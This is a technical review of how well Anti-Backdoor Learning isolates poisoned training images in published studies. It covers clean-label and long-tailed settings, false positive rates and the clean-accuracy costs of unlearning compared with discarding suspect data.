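| Attack | Source | Poisoned images | Isolated images | Recall | Precision | Clean target-class images isolated, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Chen and colleagues | 2,500 | 2,500 | 90.6% | 91% | 9% |
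| CL | Chen and colleagues | 2,500 | 3,000 | 92.5% | 77% | 27% |
| CL | *ASSET* | 500 | 750 | 87.2% | 58% | 7% |
| Sleeper Agent | *ASSET* | 500 | 750 | 73.4% | 49% | 8% |
| Narcissus | *ASSET* | 25 | about 35 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

For SIG, CL and Sleeper Agent, the overlap is much smaller than the mechanism suggests. Even in the worst case, ABL isolated 91% of the SIG images and only 9% of the clean aeroplanes. The network must have been using the wave, although it could have fitted the same images without it. The low precision at 500 poisoned images is partly due to the cut-off, which isolates 750 images, so at most 67% of them can be poisoned.

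The prediction that CL would show a larger gap than SIG does not clearly hold. In Chen and colleagues' test, ABL had slightly higher recall on CL than on SIG, but it also isolated 500 more images on CL.

Studies also disagree about CL. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that ABL isolated more than 90% of the poison, while Wu and colleagues found none in ABL's 500 lowest-loss images. One possible explanation is that Wu and colleagues ranked the losses before their network had learned the trigger, when the images damaged by CL would still have been harder to fit than clean ones. Differences in training setup or noise strength could have changed when the network learned the trigger, but neither study tested this.

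The recall of zero on Narcissus shows only that none of the 25 poisoned images ranked among the lowest 35 or so losses out of 50,000. They could still have ranked in the lowest 500, which is the size of ABL's default isolated set. *ASSET* states more generally that Narcissus losses do not fit ABL's assumption, as expected from the trigger's design. Even a perfect ranking would help ABL little, because the isolated set would contain 25 poisoned images and 475 clean ones.

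### When the gap appears

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence of a gap. It tracked the loss rank of triggered images during training for SIG, CL and CTRL (an attack with a faint frequency-based trigger). For all three, the losses dropped and then stayed low relative to the rest of the data. The paper's defence compares labels with the predictions of CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, but this comparison reveals little when the labels are correct. For clean-label attacks, the defence therefore relies mainly on the training network's own losses and flags the 10% of samples with the lowest losses at epoch 5.

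Xu and colleagues also tried to hide SIG from this ranking. They erased half of the wave at random in each training image, varied its opacity, or did both. Isolation then missed some poisoned images, but these carried little of the trigger, and it caught all the strongly marked ones. The ASR fell from 91–100% to at most 2.4%. An attacker who weakens the trigger to avoid a low loss also weakens what the network learns from it. The test used a cut-off ten times ABL's default, so it doesn't show that the default 1% would work as well.

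The loss gap may depend on training with labels. *ASSET* tested the CTRL attack in self-supervised learning, where the network learns from unlabelled images. At 1% poisoning, an adapted version of ABL found 20% of the poisoned images, and removing the isolated images reduced the ASR only from 81.4% to 46.6%. The self-supervised loss does not measure how well the network predicts a class, so a trigger that predicts the class does not necessarily lower it.

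### Attack success after isolation

The table compares the ASR on CIFAR-10 before and after ABL. The first ten rows are for ABL's unlearning, and the last five are for retraining without the isolated images. The rates from Li and colleagues are given as they list them.

| Source | Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SIG | "10%" | 99.5% | 0.1% |
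| Li and colleagues | CL | "10%" | 99.8% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | SIG | "1%" | 62.1% | 0.01% |
| Li and colleagues | CL | "1%" | 54.4% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | SIG | 5% or 8% | 94.9% | 4.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | CL | 5% or 8% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | SIG | 5% | 93.9% | 0.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | CL | 5% | 98.4% | 5.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | CTRL | 5% | 95.9% | 2.4% |
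| Zhao and Wressnegger (ResNet-18) | CL | 5% | 100% | 0.8% |
| *ASSET* | CL | 1% | 100% | 6.3% |
| *ASSET* | Sleeper Agent | 1% | 76.7% | 7.6% |
| *ASSET* | Narcissus | 0.05% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Alex and colleagues | Sinusoid (SIG) | 1% | 18.9% | 39.1% |
| Alex and colleagues | Narcissus | 0.05% | 75.6% | 81.6% |

With unlearning, ABL reduced the success rate of every clean-label attack tested to about 5% or less. It did worse against some dirty-label attacks, leaving WaNet at 81% and Dynamic at 83% in Xu and colleagues' tests. On SIG, ABL did better than DBD, which first trains without labels so that wrong ones cannot mislead the network. Ignoring labels gives little protection when they are correct, and DBD left SIG at 97.5%, although Chen and colleagues got 6.2% with the same defense.

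A low ASR is weaker evidence of good isolation for a clean-label attack than for a dirty-label one. The isolated images may be real aeroplanes whether or not they carry the trigger, and unlearning them trains the network to avoid predicting "aeroplane". If it stopped predicting that class entirely, the ASR would be zero even if the isolated set contained no poison.

Clean accuracy helps show whether the target class was damaged, because losing one of ten equal classes lowers accuracy by up to ten points. Li and colleagues' network reached 89.0% after unlearning CL at the higher rate, about the same as a network trained on clean data, so it must still have recognised most aeroplanes. Zhao and Wressnegger's ResNet-18 lost 15 points under CL, so part of its low ASR could come from a damaged target class.

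Removing the isolated images and retraining avoids this ambiguity, but it requires higher recall. In the *ASSET* experiment, ABL missed 64 CL images and 133 Sleeper Agent images, and both attacks still failed. This is consistent with *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which observes that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often. Where that holds, a defender can miss more poisoned images and still stop the attack. Narcissus is the exception, because 25 poisoned images are enough for it to succeed.

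A result for another defence, Spectre, makes the CL figure less certain. Spectre looks for outliers in the network's internal features. It found 99.8% of the CL images, but the ASR after retraining was still 100%. A single missed image seems unlikely to have sustained the attack when 64 could not.

### Whether removal can strengthen an attack

In Alex and colleagues' experiment, the sinusoid attack's ASR rose from 18.9% to 39.1% after the defence. Removing low-loss images could cause this if the aeroplanes removed were mostly clean. The attack poisoned 500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes, or 10%. If the 7,500 images that the defence removed included 2,000 clean aeroplanes and no poisoned ones, the trigger would appear in 500 of the remaining 3,000 aeroplanes, or 17%.

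The removed aeroplanes would also be the easiest ones, which show the class features most clearly. With fewer of them, the network would tend to rely more on the wave. A smaller target class would counteract this, because the network would be less likely to predict "aeroplane" for any image. The net effect is uncertain, and Alex and colleagues did not report how many poisoned or clean aeroplanes the defence removed.

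Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the undefended ASR of 18.9% was unusually low by chance. Without repeated runs, this can't be ruled out. Five of the six other defences tested also raised the sinusoid ASR on CIFAR-10, to between 19.9% and 41.4%, although these defences select images in different ways. The sixth, frequency analysis, lowered it but also reduced clean accuracy to 21%. On GTSRB, where the undefended ASR was 57.0%, ABL raised it by only four points. Retraining several times, each time without a different random 7,500 images, would show whether low-loss removal has any special effect.

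The rise for Narcissus, from 75.6% to 81.6%, is even less reliable. The undefended network had a clean accuracy of only 87.6%, while those for the other six attacks all exceeded 92%, so its training may have gone badly. Alex and colleagues also state that every attack except the sinusoid changes the labels, which would make their Narcissus a dirty-label attack.

If the labels were correct, this result would be stronger evidence against isolation than the recall of zero in *ASSET*. The defence removed the 15% of images with the lowest losses, far more than 35 images, and the backdoor survived, so at least some of the 25 poisoned images must have had higher losses than thousands of clean ones.

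## Classes of unequal size

Nearly all the CIFAR-10 experiments above used ten classes of equal size. Many real datasets are long-tailed, with thousands of images in a few classes and only dozens in others. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measures the imbalance with the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

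ABL ranks images from all classes in a single list. Chen and colleagues say this is one reason its isolation can fail, because classes naturally differ in average loss. They use the point to motivate their own method and don't measure it, but differences in class size alone can produce large differences in loss.

### How a large class fills the isolated set

A common long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 has an imbalance ratio of 100:1. The largest class keeps its 5,000 images, the smallest keeps 50, and the sizes in between shrink by a constant factor, for a total of 12,406 images. A network that learned only the label frequencies would have a loss of 0.91 on images from the largest class and 5.51 on images from the smallest.

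With its default isolation rate of 1%, ABL isolates 124 of these images. If 2.5% of the images in the largest class have lower losses than the poison, they fill the isolated set. On the balanced dataset, it would take 10% of the images in a single class to fill it.

The linear model of learning order points the same way. The margin of a clean image is proportional to its class's share of the data, so images of the largest class start with a hundred times the margin of images of the smallest. For a poisoned image to overtake the largest class, the trigger's push must satisfy

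ρs² > (c_source + c_largest) r²,

where c_source is the share of the class that the image came from. With s = 3 and r = 1, the order reversed at a poisoning rate of about 2.2% when the classes were equal. In the long-tailed dataset, the rate has to reach about 4.5% for poison made from the smallest class and 9% for poison made from the largest, where the network has far more evidence for the original label.

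### Large and small target classes

The effect on isolation depends on which class the attacker targets. The table compares the two extremes when the attacker poisons a random 1% of the images in the long-tailed dataset.

| | Largest class as target | Smallest class as target |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 124 | 124 |
| Clean images with the target label | about 4,950 | about 50 |
| Share of the target class that is poisoned | 2.4% | 71% |
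| Loss on the target label from its frequency alone | 0.89 | 4.27 |

If the target is the largest class, the poisoned images start with that class's low loss, but so do almost 5,000 clean images. The trigger has to bring the poisoned images' loss below that of the easiest few per cent of those clean images. The poison barely changes the size of the class, so the extra labels do little to lower its loss.

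If the target is the smallest class, few clean images share its label, so overlap within the class can cause at most about 50 false positives. But the poisoned images start with a much higher loss than images in the largest class. As the attacker poisons more images, the target class grows and becomes easier to fit. At 10% poisoning it would have about 1,290 images, which would make it the fourth-largest class, and nearly all of them would carry the trigger.

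Pang and colleagues also observe that poisoned samples dominate a small target class. They argue that imbalance makes attacks harder, partly because an attacker who picks images at random gets few from the small classes and so struggles to redirect those classes to the target.

*RPP* reaches the opposite conclusion for an attacker who relabels images from small classes as the largest class. On a highly imbalanced version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 18 such images were enough for an ASR above 95%. One possible reason, based on the linear model, is that the network was trained on little evidence for these images' original labels.

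### A test at five imbalance ratios

*RPP* also provides the closest thing to a controlled test of isolation under imbalance. It ran ABL as a detector on CIFAR-10, keeping one class at 5,000 images and cutting each of the other nine to the same smaller size. The attacker relabelled images from the nine small classes as the large one, and every backdoor reached an ASR above 90%. Each cell gives ABL's recall and then its false positive rate, in per cent. The dataset sizes follow from the design.

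| Imbalance ratio | Training images | BadNets | Blend | Trojan | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50,000 | 86.4 / 3.9 | 90.2 / 10.3 | 85.0 / 4.8 | 78.6 / 8.2 |
| 2:1 | 27,500 | 23.6 / 2.6 | 36.2 / 8.0 | 15.2 / 0.3 | 60.3 / 11.5 |
| 10:1 | 9,500 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 47.5 / 7.3 |
| 100:1 | 5,450 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 1.6 |

At the fifth ratio, 200:1, ABL found none of the poison from any of these attacks. Recall is hard to compare across ratios, however, because the false positive rates show that the size of the isolated set also changed. For BadNets, ABL isolated about 1,950 clean images in the balanced dataset and about 20 at 10:1. A recall of zero at 10:1 therefore means that no poisoned image was among the 20 or so images with the lowest losses. The Trojan results at 1:1 and 2:1 are hard to compare for the same reason.

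Blend and WaNet give better evidence that the ranking itself got worse. When the ratio went from 1:1 to 2:1, the false positive rate for Blend fell only from 10.3% to 8.0%, while recall dropped from 90% to 36%. For WaNet, ABL isolated a larger share of the clean images at 2:1 than at 1:1, but a smaller share of the poisoned ones.

It is less clear that class size caused this. At 2:1, the large class has twice as many images as any other, but dirty-label poisoning at 10% creates about the same imbalance on balanced CIFAR-10 by enlarging the target class, and ABL often works there. The dataset also shrank by almost half, so the network took fewer training steps per epoch. The number of poisoned images probably fell too. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, which *RPP* uses in several other tests, the balanced dataset would contain 150 poisoned images and the 100:1 dataset only 16.

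At the higher ratios, class frequency could matter a lot. At 100:1, the large class has 92% of the labels, so a network that gives this class a probability of 92% for every image has a loss of 0.09 on the images in the class. This is well below LGA's usual threshold of 0.5, so the losses of 5,000 clean images can drop below the threshold before the network has learned anything about their content.

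*RPP* attributes ABL's failure to the small number of poisoned images it isolates, often only two or three, but this describes the failure more than it explains it. The poisoned images were still detectable by another method. The paper's own detector, which adds noise to each image and measures how much the prediction changes, found 96.7% of the BadNets images at 10:1. Unlike ABL, this detector needs a small set of clean images.

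No published test appears to vary the imbalance ratio while keeping the dataset size, the number of poisoned images and the isolation rate fixed. The experiment also covers only a large target class. *RPP* tests its own detector on smaller target classes but does not report ABL's results for them.

### Results on traffic signs

On GTSRB, whose classes are naturally unequal in size, ABL worked against most attacks in Li and colleagues' tests, but Zhao and Wressnegger got mixed results. The table shows the ASR after ABL and the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with an undefended network. The poisoning rate was 10% for every attack except CL, which poisoned half the target class.

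| Attack | WideResNet-16-1, ASR | Accuracy lost | ResNet-18, ASR | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.05% | 0.6 | 0.02% | 2.0 |
| Trojan | 0.2% | 2.0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Blend | 31.7% | 7.8 | 97.7% | 6.1 |
| CL | 5.4% | 2.0 | 0.01% | 4.7 |
| Dynamic | 3.9% | 0.7 | 11.3% | 1.3 |
| WaNet | 5.6% | 2.1 | 99.9% | 8.8 |

With ResNet-18, ABL failed completely against Blend and WaNet, and these two runs also had the largest drops in clean accuracy. Isolating mostly clean images would explain both results, because unlearning them would lower clean accuracy and leave the backdoor in place. A poor choice of γ could also have lowered accuracy, even though γ was tuned for each attack.

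Unequal class sizes do not convincingly explain these failures. ABL stopped WaNet on one network but not on the other, although the class sizes were the same for both. With those same class sizes, it also stopped BadNets and Trojan on both networks.

The target class was probably also large. In the CL test, the defence DBD flagged half the dataset and caught all the poisoned images with a precision of 5.66%. This implies about 1,110 poisoned images and a target class of about 2,220, close to the largest in GTSRB. If the other attacks had the same target, 10% poisoning would have expanded it to about 5,900 images, nearly three times the size of the next class. Two-thirds of those images would have been poisoned, so poisoned images would have ranked well under any ranking that simply favoured the largest class.

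Zhao and Wressnegger note that GTSRB is also the easier dataset to learn. A network may therefore fit many clean traffic signs early, whatever the size of their classes. But Li and colleagues measured 89% precision on GTSRB without LGA, far above the figure for CIFAR-10, so easy images and unequal classes do not always ruin the ranking.

In tests by Alex and colleagues, low-loss removal also stopped only some of the single attacks on GTSRB. Isolation can therefore fail on a dataset with unequal classes, but these results do not show that the inequality causes the failure.

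### Ranking within each class

One remedy is to rank images only against others with the same label and isolate the lowest 1% of each class. Label frequency then no longer affects the ranking, because all images in a class share the same advantage from it. A large class also cannot fill the whole isolated set.

Isolating the same fraction of each class produces false positives in every unpoisoned class. If τ is the share of the dataset with the target label, only a share τ of the isolated images can come from the target class. With one target class, precision therefore cannot exceed τ, however good the ranking is.

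On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, this limits precision to 41% if the target is the largest class. If the target is the smallest class, ABL would isolate about two of its images, and precision would be below 2%. The net push against the trigger during unlearning would be about 0.40 for the largest class and almost zero for the smallest, compared with 1 for a perfect global ranking.

Isolating the same fraction of each class would lower the best possible precision even when the classes are balanced. At 10% dirty-label poisoning on ordinary CIFAR-10, 19% of the images have the target label, so this limit falls from 100% to 19%. Ranking within classes would be more useful for finding the suspicious class, after which the defender could isolate images from that class alone.

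Another option is to rank each image by how far its loss falls below the average for its label. This removes the advantage of large classes without forcing every class to contribute. However, it could fail for a small target class, because if 71% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned images largely determine the average and no longer stand out from it.

Two older detectors, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, already work one class at a time, but they also perform poorly on imbalanced data. In *RPP*'s BadNets tests, Activation Clustering's recall fell from 97.8% on balanced data to 50.8% at 10:1, and Spectral Signatures' recall fell from 93.1% to 35.2%. Both were close to zero at 200:1. Their recall declined more slowly than ABL's, but comparing images within a class did not solve the problem. No one appears to have tested ABL with either kind of class-based ranking.

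Defenders could also train with logit adjustment, a standard method for long-tailed data that corrects the network's scores for class frequency. In *RPP*, it reduced the BadNets ASR only from 99.7% to 94.3% at 200:1, so it is not a defence by itself. It might make losses easier to compare across classes, but that is also untested. Other long-tailed methods rely on strong data augmentation, which Pang and colleagues note can weaken triggers. Weaker triggers could slow the learning of the poison and make early isolation harder.

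### Effects on small classes

Alex and colleagues warn that removing suspicious images can disproportionately harm small classes. Their defence, BaDLoss, flags images whose losses develop unusually during training, and small classes may have unstable losses simply because they have little data.

Low-loss isolation carries a different risk, which is greatest when a small class is the target. Small classes tend to keep high losses, so ABL's false positives should come mostly from large classes, which are harmed less by losing images. But ABL's unlearning formula uses one average over the isolated images and another over the remaining images. If all 124 isolated images carry the smallest class's label, that class makes up the whole of the first average, while its 50 clean images make up only 0.4% of the second. The network could therefore forget the class even if every isolated image is poisoned.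 If the largest class were the target, its clean images would make up about 40% of the remaining images.

High losses can also cause errors in methods that build on ABL's ranking. Chen and colleagues treat the 20% of images with the highest loss as their first clean sample. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, this would be 2,481 images, fewer than the 2,613 in the seven smallest classes combined. The sample could consist almost entirely of images from these small classes, so differences between it and the suspected poison might reflect the classes rather than the trigger.

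When HARVEY selects low-loss images to train its backdoored network, it adds more where necessary so that every class keeps at least 1% of its original images. Zhao and Wressnegger introduced this rule to avoid bias when some classes drop out of the working subset. In long-tailed CIFAR-10, the rule would preserve 50 images of the largest class but at most one of the smallest, and it does not stop HARVEY from discarding clean images later.

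Overall clean accuracy may not reveal the damage. GTSRB's test set has unequal classes, like its training set, so forgetting one of the smallest would lower accuracy by only about half a point. Researchers usually leave CIFAR-10's test set balanced, so forgetting one class there lowers accuracy by up to ten points.

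## Measured false positives and the accuracy they cost

False positives can lower the network's clean accuracy. The drop depends on how many clean images the defender isolates and, even more, on what the defender then does with them.

### ABL's false positives on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues measured how well ABL isolates poisoned images under seven attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. On average, ABL isolated 90.6% of the poisoned images and 1.07% of the clean ones. The table covers the five attacks that they treat as dirty-label, all at 5% poisoning. One of these, Refool, adds a natural-looking reflection to the image. The last three columns are calculated from the two measured rates.

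| Attack | Recall | False positive rate | Images isolated | Clean images among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.8% | 0.68% | about 2,700 | about 320 | 88% |
| Dynamic | 93.0% | 1.42% | about 3,000 | about 670 | 78% |
| Trojan | 88.4% | 2.18% | about 3,250 | about 1,040 | 68% |
| Blend | 87.7% | 0.64% | about 2,500 | about 300 | 88% |
| Refool | 87.5% | 0.65% | about 2,500 | about 310 | 88% |

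Chen and colleagues do not state the isolation rate, but it cannot have been ABL's default of 1%, because that would have capped recall at 20%. The implied rates range from 5.0% for Blend and Refool to 6.5% for Trojan, which is close to the true poisoning rate, as with SIG and CL.

The different cut-offs also explain why Trojan looks worst. About 3,250 images were isolated but only 2,500 were poisoned, so about 750 false positives were unavoidable. Ranking errors caused the other 290 or so, slightly fewer than they caused for Blend or Refool.

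### From false positive rate to precision

Rearranging the earlier formula for the ratio of poisoned to clean images in the isolated set gives precision directly:

precision = recall × ρ / (recall × ρ + false positive rate × (1 − ρ)).

The table applies this to Chen and colleagues' averages. The third column assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same at every poisoning rate. The last column instead assumes that the defender ranks the images perfectly and always isolates 5.55% of the data, the share implied by the averages at 5% poisoning.

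| Poisoning rate | Share isolated if both rates hold | Precision if both rates hold | Highest precision at 5.55% isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 90% | 100% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 82% | 90% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 46% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 30% | 9% |

The 46% and 30% figures are optimistic because they assume that the false positive rate stays at 1.07% as the poison becomes rarer. For that to happen, the defender would have to isolate fewer images without knowing how rare the poison was. The ranking would also have to stay as accurate, but Guo and colleagues found that ABL's recall for a patch attack fell from 95% at 5% poisoning to 2% at 0.3% poisoning.

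### Methods that mark half the dataset

DBD and ASD, the method introduced in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, both treat half the dataset as suspect. In the same comparison, Chen and colleagues measured an average recall of 70.7% for DBD and 94.7% for ASD, with false positive rates of 48.9% and 47.7%.

Nearly all of these false positives come from the cut-off, which marks half of the training set. For CIFAR-10 that is 25,000 images, so at 5% poisoning even a perfect ranking would mark 22,500 clean images, a false positive rate of 47.4%. Precision could not exceed 10%. ASD reached about 9.5% and DBD about 7%, while random selection would give 5%.

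These methods can tolerate such low precision because they remove only the labels of suspect images and continue to train on the images with semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data. A clean image marked by mistake therefore loses its label but isn't deleted or unlearned. In Chen and colleagues' tests, average clean accuracy was 94.0% without a defence, 93.0% with ASD, 91.5% with DBD and 89.4% with ABL. ASD reduced accuracy the least of the three, even though it marked more than 22,000 clean images as suspect.

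Losing labels can greatly reduce a small network's accuracy. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran DBD on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about 2 points with ResNet-18 but by 20 points with WideResNet-16-1. They attribute the poor results to the smaller network's low capacity.

### Precision and recall on graph data

Lin and colleagues tested ABL on four graph datasets, poisoning 10% of the graphs and isolating 10%. Precision and recall are equal because the number of isolated graphs equals the number of poisoned ones. The accuracy and ASR columns show averages over three types of graph network.

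| Dataset | Precision and recall | False positive rate | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with ABL | ASR with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 34% | 7.3% | 96.4% | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| PROTEINS | 90% | 1.1% | 68.4% | 48.6% | 46.4% |
| PROTEINS_full | 10% | 10.0% | 71.6% | 50.7% | 40.5% |
| ENZYMES | 93% | 0.8% | 35.6% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

On PROTEINS_full, ABL did no better than random selection. Lin and colleagues attribute ABL's failures to the model learning poisoned and clean graphs at similar speeds, but the loss curves they offer as evidence are for PROTEINS, where ABL's precision was 90%. As with images, the average loss does not reliably show which examples have the lowest losses.

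LGA did not help on the AIDS dataset either. Ranking by plain cross-entropy gave a precision of 38% at the same isolation rate, slightly better than ABL's 34%. Lin and colleagues dropped LGA from their own method because it can keep graph networks from converging.

Accuracy did not track isolation precision. ABL isolated the poison most precisely on ENZYMES, yet accuracy there fell to 16.7%, the same as guessing among its six classes. Two of the three networks also had an ASR of exactly 40%. Since each result is an average of five runs, the networks may have assigned every graph to a single class in each run, and that class was the target in two of the five. If isolation was as precise in these runs, false positives can hardly explain the drop in accuracy.

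### Which score matters depends on the repair

If the defender discards the isolated set, the drop in accuracy depends on how many clean examples are lost, so the false positive rate is the relevant measure. Precision matters more for ABL's unlearning, which averages the loss over the isolated set. If 20% of the set is clean, 20% of the unlearning applies to clean images, regardless of the set's size.

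If one defender isolates 500 images, 100 of them clean, and another isolates 2,500, 500 of them clean, both have a precision of 80%. The second defender loses five times as many clean images by discarding the isolated set, but unlearning gives clean images the same total weight in both cases.

The averaging also gives each isolated image a large weight compared with each remaining one. The ratio is

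(1 − p) / p,

which is 99 at an isolation rate of 1% and 4 at 20%. With the default setting, a single false positive pushes the network away from a correct answer 99 times as hard as an ordinary image pushes it towards one, for the same size of gradient.

### Published accuracy losses

ABL can lower clean accuracy in at least four ways:

- The network no longer trains normally on the clean images in the isolated set.
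- Unlearning trains the network to get those clean images wrong.
- Unlearning of truly poisoned images goes too far and damages features that the network needs for clean ones.
- LGA holds back the clean task early in training, and the later epochs may not fully make up for it.

Published accuracy losses usually combine all four, because they compare only the final network with an undefended one. The table lists these results. *CBPF* (Xia, Hong and Wang, 2024) ran ABL with its default 1% isolation and γ = 0.5. The accuracies are averages over several attacks, except in the first three rows.

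| Source | Dataset and network | Without defence | With ABL | Largest loss under one attack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, no poison | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 89.1% | 88.4% | – |
| Li and colleagues, no poison | GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 97.9% | 96.4% | – |
| Li and colleagues, no poison | ImageNet subset, ResNet-34 | 89.9% | 88.3% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 89.4% | 12.6 (Refool) |
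| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 5.6 (SIG) |
| *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.2% | 88.7% | 11.1 (Refool) |
| *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 95.9% | 6.9 (CL) |
| *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* | ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 80.0% | 80.2% | 4.4 (Refool) |
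| Zhao and Wressnegger | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 88.5% | 14.9 (CL) |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 89.6% | 82.8% | 11.5 (Blend) |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0% | 47.2% | 12.4 (WaNet) |
| Xia and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 85.9% | 11.9 (SIG) |
| Xia and colleagues | ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 25.5 (SIG) |

The last average comes from Xia and colleagues' individual results, since their text gives 74.1%.

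Two of the CIFAR-10 replications may not be independent. For all six attacks they share, the ASRs after ABL in Chen and colleagues' table match those in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* when truncated to one decimal place. Three of the six clean accuracies also match. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, so it is safer to count the two as one replication.

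Zhao and Wressnegger tuned γ for each attack, which could have inflated the accuracy losses they measured. If they judged the results mainly by attack success rate (ASR), they may have picked settings that removed the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy.

In Li and colleagues' own tests under attack, ABL averaged 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is about 4 points below the 89.1% that the same architecture reached on unpoisoned data, a loss close to what the later studies found. ABL's average was slightly above the 83.6% of the undefended networks, but those networks were trained without data augmentation.

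When ABL was used against Refool, CL and SIG on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by more than ten points in at least one study of each attack. Forgetting the whole target class would lower accuracy by at most ten points, so ABL must have damaged other classes as well.

### Discarding compared with unlearning

Removing clean images from the training set seems to explain little of the drop in accuracy. ABL isolates only 500 images by default on CIFAR-10, and other defences discard several times as many clean images but lose much less accuracy. The table compares average CIFAR-10 results for discarding and unlearning within the same studies.

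| Study and network | Method | Clean images isolated | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Strip, discarding | about 4,400 | 0.8 |
| Xia and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ABL, unlearning | at most 500 | 7.7 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, ResNet-18 | HARVEY, discarding | about 2,400 | 0.2 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, ResNet-18 | ABL, unlearning | at most 500 | 5.2 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, WideResNet-16-1 | HARVEY, discarding | about 2,500 | 0.7 |
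| Zhao and Wressnegger, WideResNet-16-1 | ABL, unlearning | at most 500 | 6.8 |

Strip is an older filter that alters each image and checks how uncertain the network's prediction becomes. The accuracy losses for HARVEY are based on the published averages. Averaging the individual results instead gives losses of 0.3 and 0.9 points. HARVEY's precision with ResNet-18 was about 66%, so about a third of the samples it discarded were clean.

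The largest numbers of discarded clean images came from HARVEY on WideResNet-16-1. It discarded about 4,400 under Dynamic and 5,000 under WaNet, and accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.2 points, respectively. Discarding even a tenth of the clean data therefore reduced accuracy much less than unlearning at most 500 images did.

Li and colleagues' retraining experiment also showed no sign that discarding clean images lowered accuracy. Under BadNets, the retrained network reached 85.2% clean accuracy after they discarded the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It reached 86.0% after they discarded 20%, although at least 5,000 of those 10,000 images must have been clean. The small rise may be chance. Low-loss images are the easiest for the network to learn, so it can probably learn most of the same things from the remaining data.

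Excluding hard clean images lowers accuracy more than excluding easy ones. ASD initially leaves many high-loss clean images in its suspect half and recovers them in a final stage. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports that clean accuracy is only about 80% without that stage, even though the network can still train on the images without their labels.

When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced HARVEY's splitting loss with ordinary cross-entropy, the method discarded too many clean images before the final training, and accuracy under the WaNet attack fell from 93.6% to 84.1%.

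The main weakness of discarding is that it needs high recall. In Xia and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Strip's average ASR was 49%, compared with 0.4% for ABL. Strip missed 17% of the Blend images and nearly all the Refool images, and both backdoors remained after retraining.

### The cost on unpoisoned data

On a dataset with no poison, every image that ABL isolates is a false positive, and there is no true poison to unlearn too aggressively. Any loss of accuracy can only come from the images missing from training, from unlearning clean images and from LGA. In Li and colleagues' tests, these together lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on GTSRB and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset.

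Discarding samples lowers accuracy by about as much. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests with the same small network, HARVEY lost 0.9 points on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on unpoisoned GTSRB. The two methods differ greatly only on poisoned data, which suggests that much of ABL's loss there comes from how it treats the poisoned samples.

The evidence is not conclusive, because no one appears to have run ABL on unpoisoned data with ResNet-18, the network used in most of the replications. The false positives may also differ between poisoned and unpoisoned data. In a poisoned dataset, they may come mostly from the target class, for the reasons given earlier. Unlearning 100 aeroplane images could do more damage than unlearning 100 images from ten classes, whose effects partly cancel out.

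Li and colleagues did not separately measure how much LGA reduces accuracy. But in their CIFAR-10 setup, the lasting reduction at the default settings is probably below one percentage point, unless the data augmentation in ABL's middle stage hid part of it.

### Whether false positives explain the large losses

Researchers disagree about what causes ABL's worst results. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* attributes the accuracy losses under WaNet and Refool to clean images in the isolated set. Chen and colleagues blame excessive unlearning. Xia and colleagues suggest that triggers such as Blend and Refool mix with the image's content, so the network forgets part of the clean task when it unlearns the trigger.

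Chen and colleagues' measurements are evidence against the first explanation, at least for Refool. ABL's false positive rate for Refool was 0.65%, among the lowest of the seven attacks, yet accuracy fell most under Refool, by 12.6 points. Accuracy fell only 1.1 points under Trojan, which had the highest false positive rate, and less than 0.1 points under Dynamic, which had more than twice Refool's rate. This comparison is weakened because the accuracy results may come from different runs with a different isolation rate.

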